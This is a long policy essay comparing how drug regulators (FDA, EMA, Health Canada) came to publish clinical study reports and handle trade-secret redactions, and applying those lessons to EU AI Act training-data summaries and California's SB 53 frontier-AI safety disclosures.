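TSCA made health studies on chemicals public in principle, but drug regulators began by treating clinical trial reports as confidential. A company seeking approval for a medicine sent the regulator a detailed report on each trial, while doctors relied on the trials published in medical journals. The published trials turned out to make medicines look better than the full set of trials did.

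### What the journals left out

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, measured how much selective publication made the drugs look better, using the files of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator. A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in an application and state in advance how it will analyse the data. It must then report the results using those methods, so it cannot quietly replace a disappointing outcome with a better one. The FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients, and the researchers looked for a journal article on each trial.

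| The FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published, agreeing with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA's verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94%. The FDA counted 38 out of 74, or 51%. In the 11 articles that contradicted the FDA, the authors presented a different, favourable result as the main one, and nine of the articles left out the planned main result.

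Journal articles also overstated how well the drugs worked. The researchers measured the drugs' benefit by effect size, which is the average difference between patients on the drug and patients on a placebo, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much patients vary). The effect size was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files. The drugs did beat the placebo in the FDA's files, but by about a quarter less than in the journals.

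Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held articles back or editors had rejected them. Confidentiality can't be the whole explanation, because four of the FDA's reviews were on its website and the researchers' colleagues had obtained the other eight through freedom of information requests. Busy doctors would not have known to look for the missing results, even though a determined researcher could find them.

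The bias varies by drug class. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* reports that 4 of 24 antipsychotic trials were unpublished and that the journals' effect sizes were only slightly higher than the FDA's. The bias has also shrunk for newer antidepressants. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in an update of the first study, looked at 30 trials of four antidepressants approved from 2008 to 2013. Journals had accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative trials, or 47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs by the update's count. The exaggeration in effect size had halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. New rules on registering trials and reporting their results took effect between the two groups of drugs and may explain the improvement, though four drugs are too few to be sure.

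### The Tamiflu reports

Companies describe a trial to regulators in a clinical study report, which includes the trial's plan and often runs to thousands of pages. German researchers cited in *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* checked how often different documents gave complete information on 12 basic points, such as the main outcome and the side effects. Study reports did so 90% of the time, compared with 46% for journal articles.

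Before the 2009 influenza pandemic, the United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of Tamiflu, a drug made by the Swiss company Roche. Health agencies in several countries expected it to prevent complications and keep people out of hospital. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) traces most of the claims for these benefits to a single 2003 analysis of ten of Roche's own trials. Eight of the ten had never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, according to *Tug of war for antiviral drugs data* (Belluz, 2014). The Cochrane Collaboration, a network of researchers who review medical evidence, relied on the analysis in 2006. In 2009 Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, wrote that he could not verify it.

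Tom Jefferson, who led the Cochrane work, asked Roche for the data in September 2009. The company wanted the reviewers to sign an agreement to keep both the data and the agreement's existence secret. They refused because readers would again have been unable to see the evidence behind the review. In December Roche publicly promised full study reports within days, but then supplied about 3,200 pages, a fraction of the total.

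Doshi and colleagues list the reasons Roche gave over the next two years: another group was doing a similar analysis, the reviewers lacked independence, they already had everything they needed, and checking the data was the regulators' job. Roche mentioned commercial secrecy only in passing, in a phrase about data exclusivity and intellectual property, and did not say which pages it applied to.

The companies give a different account. GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), which makes a similar drug called Relenza, received the same request. Its head of research, Patrick Vallance, told Belluz that 15 to 20 people had worked part-time for three years to find old files, and that an outside firm hired to remove patients' details had blacked out too much. A Roche manager said that nobody had asked for such reports before and that the company had not wanted to act differently from the rest of the industry. These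 explanations may well account for the delay, but neither identifies a secret that a competitor could have used.

In April 2013, Roche offered researchers reports on all 74 of its Tamiflu trials (Cohen, 2013, *Roche offers researchers access to all Tamiflu trials*). By September, the reviewers had received more than 160,000 pages from Roche and the maker of Relenza, without conditions. The review that followed in 2014 covered 20 trials of Tamiflu and 26 of Relenza, with over 24,000 patients (Testing Treatments, *Tamiflu*). The reviewers found that Tamiflu shortened symptoms modestly, but they found no proof that it prevented hospital admissions or serious complications. They also found harms that the published articles had not fully reported.

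Roche disagreed with the conclusions, but other people could now check them because the reviewers had published all 107 study reports they used, as they explain in Dryad's *Tamiflu, Relenza, and influenza* (2014). A later review by other researchers, *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza*, used the same files.

The FDA had seen the ten trials when it approved Tamiflu in 1999. It concluded that Roche had not shown that the drug reduced complications, and made the company say so on the label. Other American health agencies claimed the benefit anyway, and the FDA did not challenge them. The government bought the drug on a mistaken belief about what the evidence showed, even though its own regulator's finding was public. European regulators knew less. They did not have the full reports for at least 15 trials, apparently because they had never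 asked for them.

### How the European Medicines Agency opened its files

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses medicines for the European Union. Like other EU bodies, it must give the public access to its documents unless an exception applies, and one exception protects commercial interests. For years the EMA read that exception broadly, and the European Ombudsman criticised it for doing so. In November 2010 the EMA announced that it would release study reports on request once it had reached a decision on the drug. The new policy, Policy 0043, took effect that December.

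In October 2014 the EMA adopted Policy 0070, under which it publishes clinical reports without anyone having to request them. It publishes the reports in each application the policy covers, whether the drug is approved or refused or the company withdraws the application. Anyone who registers may read them on screen, and people who prove their identity may download them for non-commercial research. The agency does not publish data on individual patients.

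Disclosure then depends on what counts as commercially confidential information. Arnold & Porter (2019) explain that the older policy defined this as non-public information whose disclosure might harm the owner's "economic interest or competitive position". In Policy 0070, the European Medicines Agency (2019) refers to the company's "legitimate economic interest" and adds that clinical data generally do not count as commercially confidential. It would be hard to call a company's economic interest in hiding a side effect legitimate.

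An annex lists the kinds of passage that might qualify, including the specifications of a company's own laboratory tests, advice it received from regulators outside the EU, and exploratory measurements that hint at its future plans. As an example of such measurements, the EMA describes a trial of an anti-inflammatory drug in which the company also measured fats in patients' blood to guide later research. A rival who read about those measurements might guess the drug's next use before the company could patent it.

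### One redaction request

Suppose a company has invented a blood test that measures the concentration of its new drug. It asks the EMA to withhold two passages from a study report. One describes how the test works, and the other is a table of side effects that the company thinks newspapers will misread.

According to Henry-Eude (2015), *Guidance to pharmaceutical industry on redacting commercially confidential information*, a company must fill in a table with a separate justification for each passage it wants to redact, and citing the annex is not enough. For each passage, the company must identify the text, explain what is innovative about it, name the development programme it belongs to and show how disclosure would harm the company.

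The EMA can reject a proposed redaction on five grounds: the information is already public, it is common knowledge among scientists, the public interest favours disclosure, the justification is insufficient, or the justification is irrelevant. Under the public-interest ground, Henry-Eude lists trial protocols, statistical methods and the main outcomes measured.

The company first writes that the blood test took a great deal of time and money to develop. Henry-Eude gives a nearly identical statement as an example of an inadequate justification, so the EMA asks for more. The company replies that its combination of reagents is new, that no patent or article describes it, and that a named competitor is working on a similar drug and could use it. The agency would probably accept that. For the side effects, the company argues that readers could take the table out of context and get a misleading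 picture of the drug's safety. Henry-Eude also lists this argument as one the agency will not accept. Better drafting would hardly help, because the company fears harm from what patients and doctors would think of the drug.

In 2015 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) allowed 47 days for this process. Quigley (2023), in *Transparency*, gives a later timetable that allows up to 84 days for the review and sets publication within 120 days of the scientific committee's opinion. A company that still objects can take the EMA to court. The EMA does not publish the table of justifications, so outsiders cannot see why it accepted a redaction.

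The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has accepted few commercial redactions. In 2022 it published documents from 46 procedures concerning Covid-19 products. Companies proposed commercial redactions in seven of these, and the agency accepted some in three. The accepted redactions totalled 21 pages, or 0.01% (European Medicines Agency 2023), which implies that the agency published roughly 200,000 pages. Covid-19 products were unusual, but Quigley reports the same percentage for 2018.

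Some of the commercial detail may have moved elsewhere. Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA's Clinical Data Publication Policy* reports a Janssen official's advice that the safest course is to leave sensitive information out of the reports from the start. This does no harm if the company puts its manufacturing secrets in another part of the application, where the regulator can still read them, but it would if companies began to omit information that readers need to interpret the results.

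The policy has also been easier to interrupt than a statute would be. Clinical Trials Arena notes that the EMA wrote it without a clear legal duty to publish. The agency later suspended it for everything except Covid-19 medicines. Publication resumed for new active substances in September 2023. According to Kirkegaard (2025), it has covered a much wider range of applications since April 2025.

### PTC Therapeutics and MSD

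Companies challenged the EMA in court from the start. AbbVie and InterMune sued in 2013 and settled. PTC Therapeutics and MSD Animal Health took their cases to the Court of Justice, which ruled against both on 22 January 2020. PTC wanted confidentiality for a clinical study report on Translarna, a medicine for a rare muscle disease, and MSD wanted it for toxicology tests on Bravecto, a veterinary medicine. Röttger-Wirtz (2018), in *The EMA Access to Documents Policy put to Trial*, points out that a competitor had requested the documents in each case.

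Both companies argued that the law should presume such reports entirely confidential. They said that rivals could use the reports to seek approval for competing products, especially outside Europe, and that a report might be valuable as a whole even if many of its parts were public. Google similarly argues that facts about how it trains its models can be valuable in combination.

The Court's adviser, Advocate General Hogan, agreed that there should be a presumption and recommended overturning the lower court's rulings in the EMA's favor. *We Can Only Presume* (2021), a note on the case, records that he quoted from *ClientEarth*, an earlier Court judgment on access to documents. The practical argument for his view is that study reports are long and similar in structure, so if most of them contain something a rival could use, arguing about each page is wasteful. The EMA's experience suggests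 that most of them contain very little such information.

The Court rejected the presumption. As Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020) puts it, a presumption is "merely an option" for an agency, which may always examine the document itself. The EMA had done that. Van Bael & Bellis' *Court of Justice of European Union Confirms General Court's Judgments* (2020) lists what it had already removed from PTC's report, including batch numbers, exploratory tests, discussions with the FDA and the method for measuring drug concentrations. (This leaves the choice with the agency, so a more secretive one might choose differently.)

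A company that wants more information withheld must show how disclosure would "specifically and actually" undermine its interests. It has to point to particular passages, describe the nature, purpose and scope of the data, and show a reasonably foreseeable risk that someone will misuse the data. It must do this before the agency decides, and the Court gave no weight to witness statements that arrived afterwards. According to The IPKat's *The right of the public to access documents* (2020), the Court did correct the lower court on one point in the companies' favour, holding that the harm need not be serious.

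PTC and MSD failed at the first step because they had not identified the passages that worried them or shown that their methods were new. The lower court had also dismissed the argument based on cost, since every drug company pays for its studies. The judgments do not force a company to give up a real secret, because the cases before the Court did not involve one.

### Canada and the United States

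Canada reached a similar result through a court case and then new regulations. Peter Doshi, one of the Tamiflu reviewers, asked Health Canada for study reports on several products, including Tamiflu, and the department insisted on a confidentiality agreement. In 2018 the Federal Court found this demand unreasonable. Under regulations that took effect the next year, clinical information in a drug application stops being confidential business information once Health Canada has made its final decision. The exceptions are data that the company did not use to support the application and tests or methods that only the manufacturer uses.

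The Canadian rule works mainly by category, so Canadian officials have less to decide than EMA officials do. The two agencies work together, and Quigley describes a joint template for reporting how a company has anonymised its data. Publication by one agency also makes secrecy harder to maintain at the other, because the EMA rejects a redaction if the information is already on another regulator's website.

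The FDA has not gone nearly as far. It publishes its own reviews of the drugs it approves, which made Turner and colleagues' work possible, and in 2025 it began publishing letters rejecting applications. But it does not routinely publish companies' study reports, and only one company took part when it tried a pilot scheme in 2018.

Companies can also keep information secret more easily under American law. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information can be exempt from a freedom of information request if its owner customarily keeps it private, without proof of substantial competitive harm. (Since 2016 agencies have also had to foresee some harm before withholding a document, and lower courts have disagreed about what that adds.) PTC could have met that test much more easily, since it had certainly kept its report private. The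 difference matters less for an American company that also sells in Europe and Canada, because the same report may be published there.

### Did rivals take a free ride?

Industry predicted that competitors would use published reports to win approval without doing the work themselves, and that companies would then invest less in research. The first prediction has some support, because competitors requested the reports in the PTC and MSD cases, presumably expecting to learn something from them.

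Copying is harder than the prediction assumes, though. European law protects drug data from reuse much as it protects pesticide studies, and PTC's drug also had ten years of market exclusivity. The published reports leave out how to make the drug. Users of the EMA's website also agree not to use a report to support an application anywhere in the world, but this protects companies only if it is enforced, and the EMA leaves enforcement to them.

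The remaining danger is mostly in foreign countries whose regulators might accept a downloaded report from a rival. Let *s* be the share of a drug's expected earnings that comes from these countries, and *q* the chance that a rival takes all of that share. Publication then reduces the company's expected earnings by a fraction *qs*. If *s* is 20% and *q* is 10% (both figures are invented), the loss is 2%, and publication would deter only research that the company expected to be barely profitable. The industry's case would be serious if *q* were much larger. PTC had the opportunity to show that the risk was real, but the lower court found that it had offered no proof.

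Companies' later experience is mildly reassuring. GSK shared data from its trials through a website, and Vallance told Belluz in 2014 that this had shown "it's not this great risk that people have sometimes claimed". But he was defending his own company's policy, and he spoke before anything had been published under Policy 0070.

None of this measures research that companies decided not to do. Measuring that would require comparing investment in drugs that fall under the policy with investment in similar drugs that do not, over the decade or more that a drug takes to develop. This would be difficult because most large companies sell in Europe and so fall under the policy. Counting foreign approvals that relied on a downloaded report would be easier and would test the first prediction directly.

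Some of what industry calls free-riding is desirable. If one company learns from a published report that a type of drug does not work, it can avoid giving a similar one to another thousand patients. The EMA says it wants developers to learn from each other's failures.

### Artificial intelligence without an application file

The EMA's distinction would work fairly well for AI. A developer would publish the results and design of a dangerous-capability test, and could withhold the test materials only if it showed what was new about them. It could not redact a result just because readers might misunderstand it.

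The procedure is harder to apply to frontier AI because it depends on a company having to seek approval. A drug company must produce evidence in a standard format and submit it to an agency, and the public can ask that agency for a copy. A developer can generally release a frontier model without permission, so there may be no file to publish. Even with drugs, the public could not get some Tamiflu reports from the EMA because the agency had never requested them.

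Turner and colleagues could count the missing trials only because companies had registered them beforehand. When a developer publishes a risk evaluation of a model, readers usually have no such register, so they cannot tell how many other evaluations it ran or how it chose which to report. Developers could register the tests they intend to base a release decision on, and name the main measure in advance. Registering every test would be impractical, because engineers run tests on a model throughout the day, whereas a clinical trial takes months to set up.

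Drug companies also face different incentives from AI developers. They cannot respond to Policy 0070 by skipping trials, because regulators will not approve a drug without them. An AI developer that must publish its test results but is not required to test can avoid disclosing bad results by testing less, as in Polinsky and Shavell's model. A publication rule copied from medicine would therefore need to include a duty to run certain tests. Drug regulators imposed such a duty long before they began publishing trial results.

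## Public summaries of AI training data in the European Union

An AI developer usually has no approval file that the public can ask to see. However, Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train every general-purpose model. This requirement covers free, open models as well as commercial ones. Most of the other information that Article 53 requires goes confidentially to regulators or to companies that build products on the model.

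According to recital 107, part of the Act's preamble, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and take account of trade secrets. It should also help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to enforce their rights. A developer therefore has to mention every kind of source it used but need not list every book.

Developers must fill in a form that the European Commission issued on 24 July 2025. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the form as the result of a "careful balancing exercise" between openness and commercial secrecy. The Commission struck this balance once for all developers when it chose the form's questions. It left out most of what a developer might want to keep secret, so developers don't have to claim secrecy and substantiate the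 claim, as companies must under EPCRA or at the EMA.

### Filling in the form

A developer might train a chatbot on public datasets, pages gathered by its own web crawler, a licensed newspaper archive, its users' conversations and text written by an older model. In its public summary, it would first name the model and tick one of three bands for the size of the training data. For text, the bands are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. It would also give the latest date on which it collected data and describe the languages covered, but it would not have to reveal the proportions of its sources.

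The bands are too wide to help a rival. If AI21 had ticked the middle band instead of giving an exact number of tokens, the earlier estimate of 83 billion parameters would have become anything from

(6.00 × 10²³) ÷ (6 × 10¹³) = 10 billion

to

(6.00 × 10²³) ÷ (6 × 10⁹) = 100 trillion.

A competitor could do better by guessing.

The developer then goes through its sources one by one. The table starts with those that require the most detail.

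| Source of data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Websites it crawled itself | The crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour, the dates, the types of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| Public datasets | A name and link for each large one, and a general description of the rest |
| Text or images made by AI | The names of any models on the market that produced them, and some information about unreleased ones |
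| Its own users | Whether it used their data, what kind of data, and which services the data came from |
| Private datasets from third parties | Names of the main ones if they are already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has such licences, and for what kinds of data |

The Commission asks for less detail about training data where the claim to secrecy is stronger. The name of a public dataset is hardly secret, since anyone can download the data, whereas a private dataset may have cost a great deal to compile. For licensed data, the Commission also reasons that rightsholders already know about the agreements they signed. That is true of a newspaper that licensed its archive, but not of a researcher who wants to know what the model was trained on and was not a party to any agreement.

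A public dataset counts as "large" if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind, so a developer never has to name more than 33 of each kind. The list of domain names can be much longer, since a developer that crawled a million websites would have to list 100,000 of them. (Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is lower.) The owners of the other 900,000 could not tell from the list whether the developer had used their pages. The Commission recommends that developers answer these owners when they ask, but doesn't require it.

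The list also leaves out websites whose pages the developer obtained from someone else's collection. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, counts as a public dataset, so a developer that takes all its web text from there must name Common Crawl but need not list any domains.

The think tank Open Future had drafted a rival template with the Mozilla Foundation. In its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), Zuzanna Warso points out that the Commission did not say how to measure "content" across text, images and video when choosing which domains to list. Suppose a developer crawled 950 text sites and 50 video sites and must list 100 of them. All the video sites will probably appear if it measures by file size, because video takes up so much storage, but perhaps none will if it counts words. Open Future had proposed a separate list for each kind of data, covering the top 5% or 100,000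 domains.

In the last part of the form, the developer describes how it respected website owners' decisions to opt out of data mining and what it did to remove illegal content.

### Which objections concern trade secrets

A developer's best argument for publishing no more than this is that skill in choosing data is a large part of what makes its model better than others. Margoni and King, two legal scholars at KU Leuven in Belgium, partly agree, because they think the "recipe" for selecting data, such as the instructions that tell a crawler which pages to collect, could be a trade secret. But the Commission asks only which data were selected, and Margoni and King doubt that huge collections of public material are secret or well-defined enough to qualify as trade secrets. They make an exception for specialised datasets that a company has compiled and guarded, such as annotated medical images,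 and for those a general description is enough.

Even when a source is public, a particular company's use of it may be a trade secret, as with the dye factory's amine. A rival might save some experiments by learning that a leading developer had drawn heavily on an obscure forum. Publishing the names of sources without their proportions protects the developer, a compromise much like the single list of chemicals for a fracking well.

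Google's worry that individually harmless facts may together reveal a secret applies to lists of sources too. Margoni and King reply that many different ways of filtering and weighting data could produce the same list, so a rival would be relying on conjecture. That would not make the recipe "readily accessible" in the legal sense, they argue, so it would remain a trade secret. But a rival can still profit from a good guess. Such a leak is most likely to come from the list of domains. Nobody has been able to find out how serious it would be, because no developer had published the list as of August 2026, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026).

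Developers also have reason to fear lawsuits. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz say in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that AI companies became more secretive partly for competitive advantage and partly to avoid liability. Reddit, for example, sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments. A developer may reasonably worry about weak claims that are expensive to defend against. But a fact is not a trade secret if its only value lies in keeping possible plaintiffs ignorant, just as Solvay's rat studies were not trade secrets. Legislators also created the duty to publish summaries partly so that rightsholders could enforce their rights, which sometimes means suing.

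Rightsholders answer that they cannot prove their claims without this information. Like Company, a news publisher, sued Google in Hungary over its Gemini chatbot, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on 3 November, the Court's adviser found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the company's articles, so he treated the questions about training as hypothetical. A list of crawled domains might have settled whether Google had done so, if Like Company's website was large enough to be included.

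### Who should check what developers leave out

Because the form has no procedure for claiming secrecy, a developer that wants to hide more than the Commission intended to allow can answer vaguely. Open Future predicted that a company asked about illegal content could write that it had used appropriate, state-of-the-art filters and technically comply. Readers cannot tell from such an answer whether the company is protecting a secret, does not know, or did not make the effort to answer fully.

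Margoni and King would have a public authority decide. They rely on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, a case about a person's right to learn how a credit-scoring company had used their personal data. The company cited trade secrets and refused full disclosure. The Court of Justice held that the company must at least show the disputed information to an authority or court, which would then weigh the interests in that case. In *Antea Polska*, an earlier case on public contracts, the Court held that officials may not simply accept a bidder's word that something is secret, and that they must disclose the essence of genuine secrets in neutral terms where possible.

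Applied to training data, this would give the public the names of the main datasets, an annotated list of domains and figures on how far the developer had respected opt-outs. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, would get a declaration for each claimed secret, with the sensitive details attached. The Office would give reasons for its decision on each claim, and a public register would record the decisions without identifying the companies.

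Margoni and King are right that Article 78, the Act's confidentiality rule, restricts what officials may pass on and does not excuse a developer from publishing its summary. Their procedure is also fairer than letting companies decide for themselves. But it would take a lot of staff time, as the EPA's backlog suggests, and the AI Office has only around 125 employees for all its work, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. The Office could get much of the benefit with less work by first insisting that developers answer the questions already on the form.

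### How good are the summaries?

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) presents a method for grading the summaries, devised by Blankvoort and Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin and Gahntz of Mozilla. They split the form into 242 points and scored each as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0), giving more weight to important questions. They then gave each summary one grade for transparency (how clearly and fully the developer had answered) and another for usefulness (how easily people could find, understand and act on the answers).

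In January 2026 they found only four summaries, none from a leading developer. They also scored a Microsoft document about its Phi-4 model that resembled the form. Apertus, a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The Microsoft document scored 33% and 25%. When asked at one point whether it had used public data, Microsoft answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The other three summaries, from Hugging Face, SpeakLeash and Bria AI, scored between 71% and 95% on both measures.

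The number of summaries has since grown quickly. By early August the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 and thought that 20 more were missing. By early December its online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded, and 46 models whose summaries the lab judged to be missing. The table shows some of the grades.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
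| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Fifteen of the 64 graded summaries got a B or better for transparency, and none of those came from the big developers in the table. The typical faults in August were basic. Most developers said they had used Common Crawl but not which version, so nobody could look up which pages it contained. Mistral did not name its crawler, and Anthropic wrote that "some data" ran up to a certain date.

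These grades are the graders' own judgements, and developers could fairly object to parts of the method. The graders counted optional questions as compulsory, so a developer that answered only what the law requires would lose marks. One person scored each summary and a second checked the result with the first, which is a weaker safeguard than the independent double scoring used for the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The paper describes the overall score as an average of the section scores, but by that rule SmolLM3 would have got about 70% for usefulness instead of the published 86%. One of the graders also works for Mozilla, which had campaigned for a more demanding form and so has a stake in the result.

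A summary can also receive a high grade because the form required little. Bria AI, which received a B+ and an A in the paper, trained its model only on licensed data, and developers have to disclose almost nothing about such data. Outsiders also cannot check a summary against the training data, so a well-written false one might receive a high grade.

Still, these problems probably don't explain the whole gap, because the list of domains and the names of crawlers are compulsory. Blankvoort and colleagues argue that if small teams can fill in the form properly, rich companies can too. They are right about the effort involved, but a research group that wants others to copy its work loses much less by disclosing this information.

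Developers have said little publicly about why summaries are missing. When Euractiv, a news site on EU affairs, asked in January 2026, Google and OpenAI said they were working to understand the requirements, according to Blankvoort and colleagues. The list of missing summaries is also uncertain, because some may exist that nobody has found and some models may not need their own. For instance, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which would be legitimate if Sol were only a modified version of Luna.

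A missing summary does not always suggest a secret. Four of the 46 models are from IBM, which did far better than most companies on the Transparency Index. Another is from Bria AI, which could have reused most of its earlier answers.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duty to publish began on 2 August 2025 for new models. Developers have until 2 August 2027 for models that were on the market before then, and Open Future worried that some would pass off new models as updates of old ones to get the extra time. The AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

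The Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and describes the Office's approach until then as very cooperative. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. It reports that one set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries nor joined informal talks with the Office. The Commission has not named them. A request is a preliminary step, but a company can be fined for responding with incorrect or misleading information. According to the tracker, the Office was still investigating in December.

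The prospect of fines seems to have prompted developers to publish summaries. In January, when nobody could punish them, the graders found no summaries from the leading developers, and by December most had published several. The rise from 39 to 80 is harder to interpret, because developers kept releasing models and Microsoft also published summaries for some old ones.

The AI Office checks whether a developer has filled in the form properly, but not whether it used a particular book or article. A publisher who thinks a summary is inadequate also has trouble complaining. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the Office's general complaints tool does not cover the duties in Article 53. Whistleblowers and companies that build on a model each have a separate channel, but rightsholders, whom recital 107 mentions explicitly, can use these channels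 only if they also belong to one of those groups.

From late September to 3 November 2026, the Commission consulted on changes to copyright law. According to Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026), the options include independent audits and a rebuttable presumption, linked to the transparency duties, under which a court would assume that a developer had used a given work unless the developer proved otherwise. If that presumption applied whenever a developer failed to list the websites it had crawled, copyright holders could win lawsuits more easily, and developers who now withhold the list for fear of being sued would have a reason to provide it. The Commission has not said which options it prefers.

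### What the summaries reveal about danger

Copyright was the main reason for the summaries, but the Commission also hoped that they would help researchers assess a model's "potential risks and harms". A researcher who knows which version of a public dataset a developer used can search it for private information or instructions for making weapons. A hospital choosing a chatbot can also see whether the developer trained it on the local language, and users can learn whether the developer trains its models on their conversations.

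The question about illegal content comes closest to an ordinary safety question. A developer must describe in general terms how it kept out material such as child sexual abuse images and terrorist propaganda, without revealing trade secrets. In August the AI Accountability Lab found that xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child abuse material. The Commission had opened an investigation into X over Grok in January, after manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material appeared on the platform (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). xAI may have filtered its data without saying so, but trade secrecy cannot explain the omission, because a general statement about filtering would have given competitors nothing.

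The form omits much of what an outsider would want to know about catastrophic risk. Scientific papers about dangerous viruses are mostly legal, so a developer need not say whether it removed them, nor whether the training data included test questions. Even a perfect description of the data would not show what the model can do. That is covered by testing and by the separate safety documents required for the most advanced models.

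The form has these gaps because the Commission asked for specific details only where people need them to exercise rights under EU law. A publisher has a copyright to enforce, but a person whom a model might harm has no comparable right that depends on knowing whether the developer filtered out virology papers. The Commission can revise the form, and it could ask developers whether they removed such papers and whether they checked their data for test questions. Yes-or-no answers would not reveal how they choose or mix their data.

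## Redactions under frontier AI safety laws

Training-data summaries leave out facts about catastrophic risk that are more likely to appear in a developer's safety framework (its published account of how it assesses and limits such risk) or in the report it publishes with each new model. Developers used to publish both voluntarily, but California has required them since 1 January 2026 under a law usually called SB 53. New York and Illinois have adopted laws with much the same wording.

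All three states let a developer redact trade secrets before publishing. Much of the commentary on these rules dates from 2025 and describes drafts, some of which gave officials more power to check redactions than the final laws do.

### From draft to publication in California

Most of the duties in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model would contribute by giving expert help with a weapon such as a pathogen, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

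Suppose a developer has drafted its framework, which must cover ten topics, including how it decides whether a model's capabilities are dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The company's lawyers are worried about four passages, which describe a cheap new test of whether a model can help make a pathogen, the layout of the systems that store the weights, test questions licensed from an outside firm, and the finding that one dangerous request in 100 gets past the model's safeguards.

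The developer may redact information when "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The new test is plausibly a trade secret, and the storage layout is a cybersecurity matter. The failure rate is hardly a trade secret and should not be redacted.

Redacting the licensed questions is harder to justify, because the law mentions only the developer's own trade secrets and the questions belong to someone else. Martinez (2025) points out that developers often promise confidentiality to the firms that help them build and evaluate models, so they are unsure how to keep those promises while obeying SB 53. A contractual promise is not a federal or state law, but publishing another firm's secret may break trade secret law, which would probably justify the redaction. The developer could also avoid the problem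 by describing the questions in general terms.

California's law requires a developer to describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting. This is better than a bare "confidential", but the law sets no standard for an adequate justification, so a developer could write only "testing method; trade secret". It does not have to show what is new about the redacted passage, whereas a drug company seeking a redaction from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) does.

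The developer must also keep the unredacted text for five years but doesn't have to send it to anyone, so the requirement matters mainly if the state's Attorney General investigates or somebody sues.

A developer can also avoid redactions by writing less. The law requires it to describe only how it "approaches" each topic. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards for what developers disclose. The report on a new model, due by the day the model is released, needs only to summarize the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A developer that leaves the failure rate out of the draft does not have to redact it or justify a redaction.

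SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that called its safeguards highly reliable while leaving out a high failure rate might break that rule, although it would have a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that said little about its safeguards would run less legal risk.

### Reports that go only to the state

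The public learns even less about models that a developer uses internally. The framework must describe the developer's general approach to the risks of internal use, but the developer sends summaries of its actual assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It must also report a critical safety incident to the Office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public cannot get these summaries or incident reports through a public-records request.

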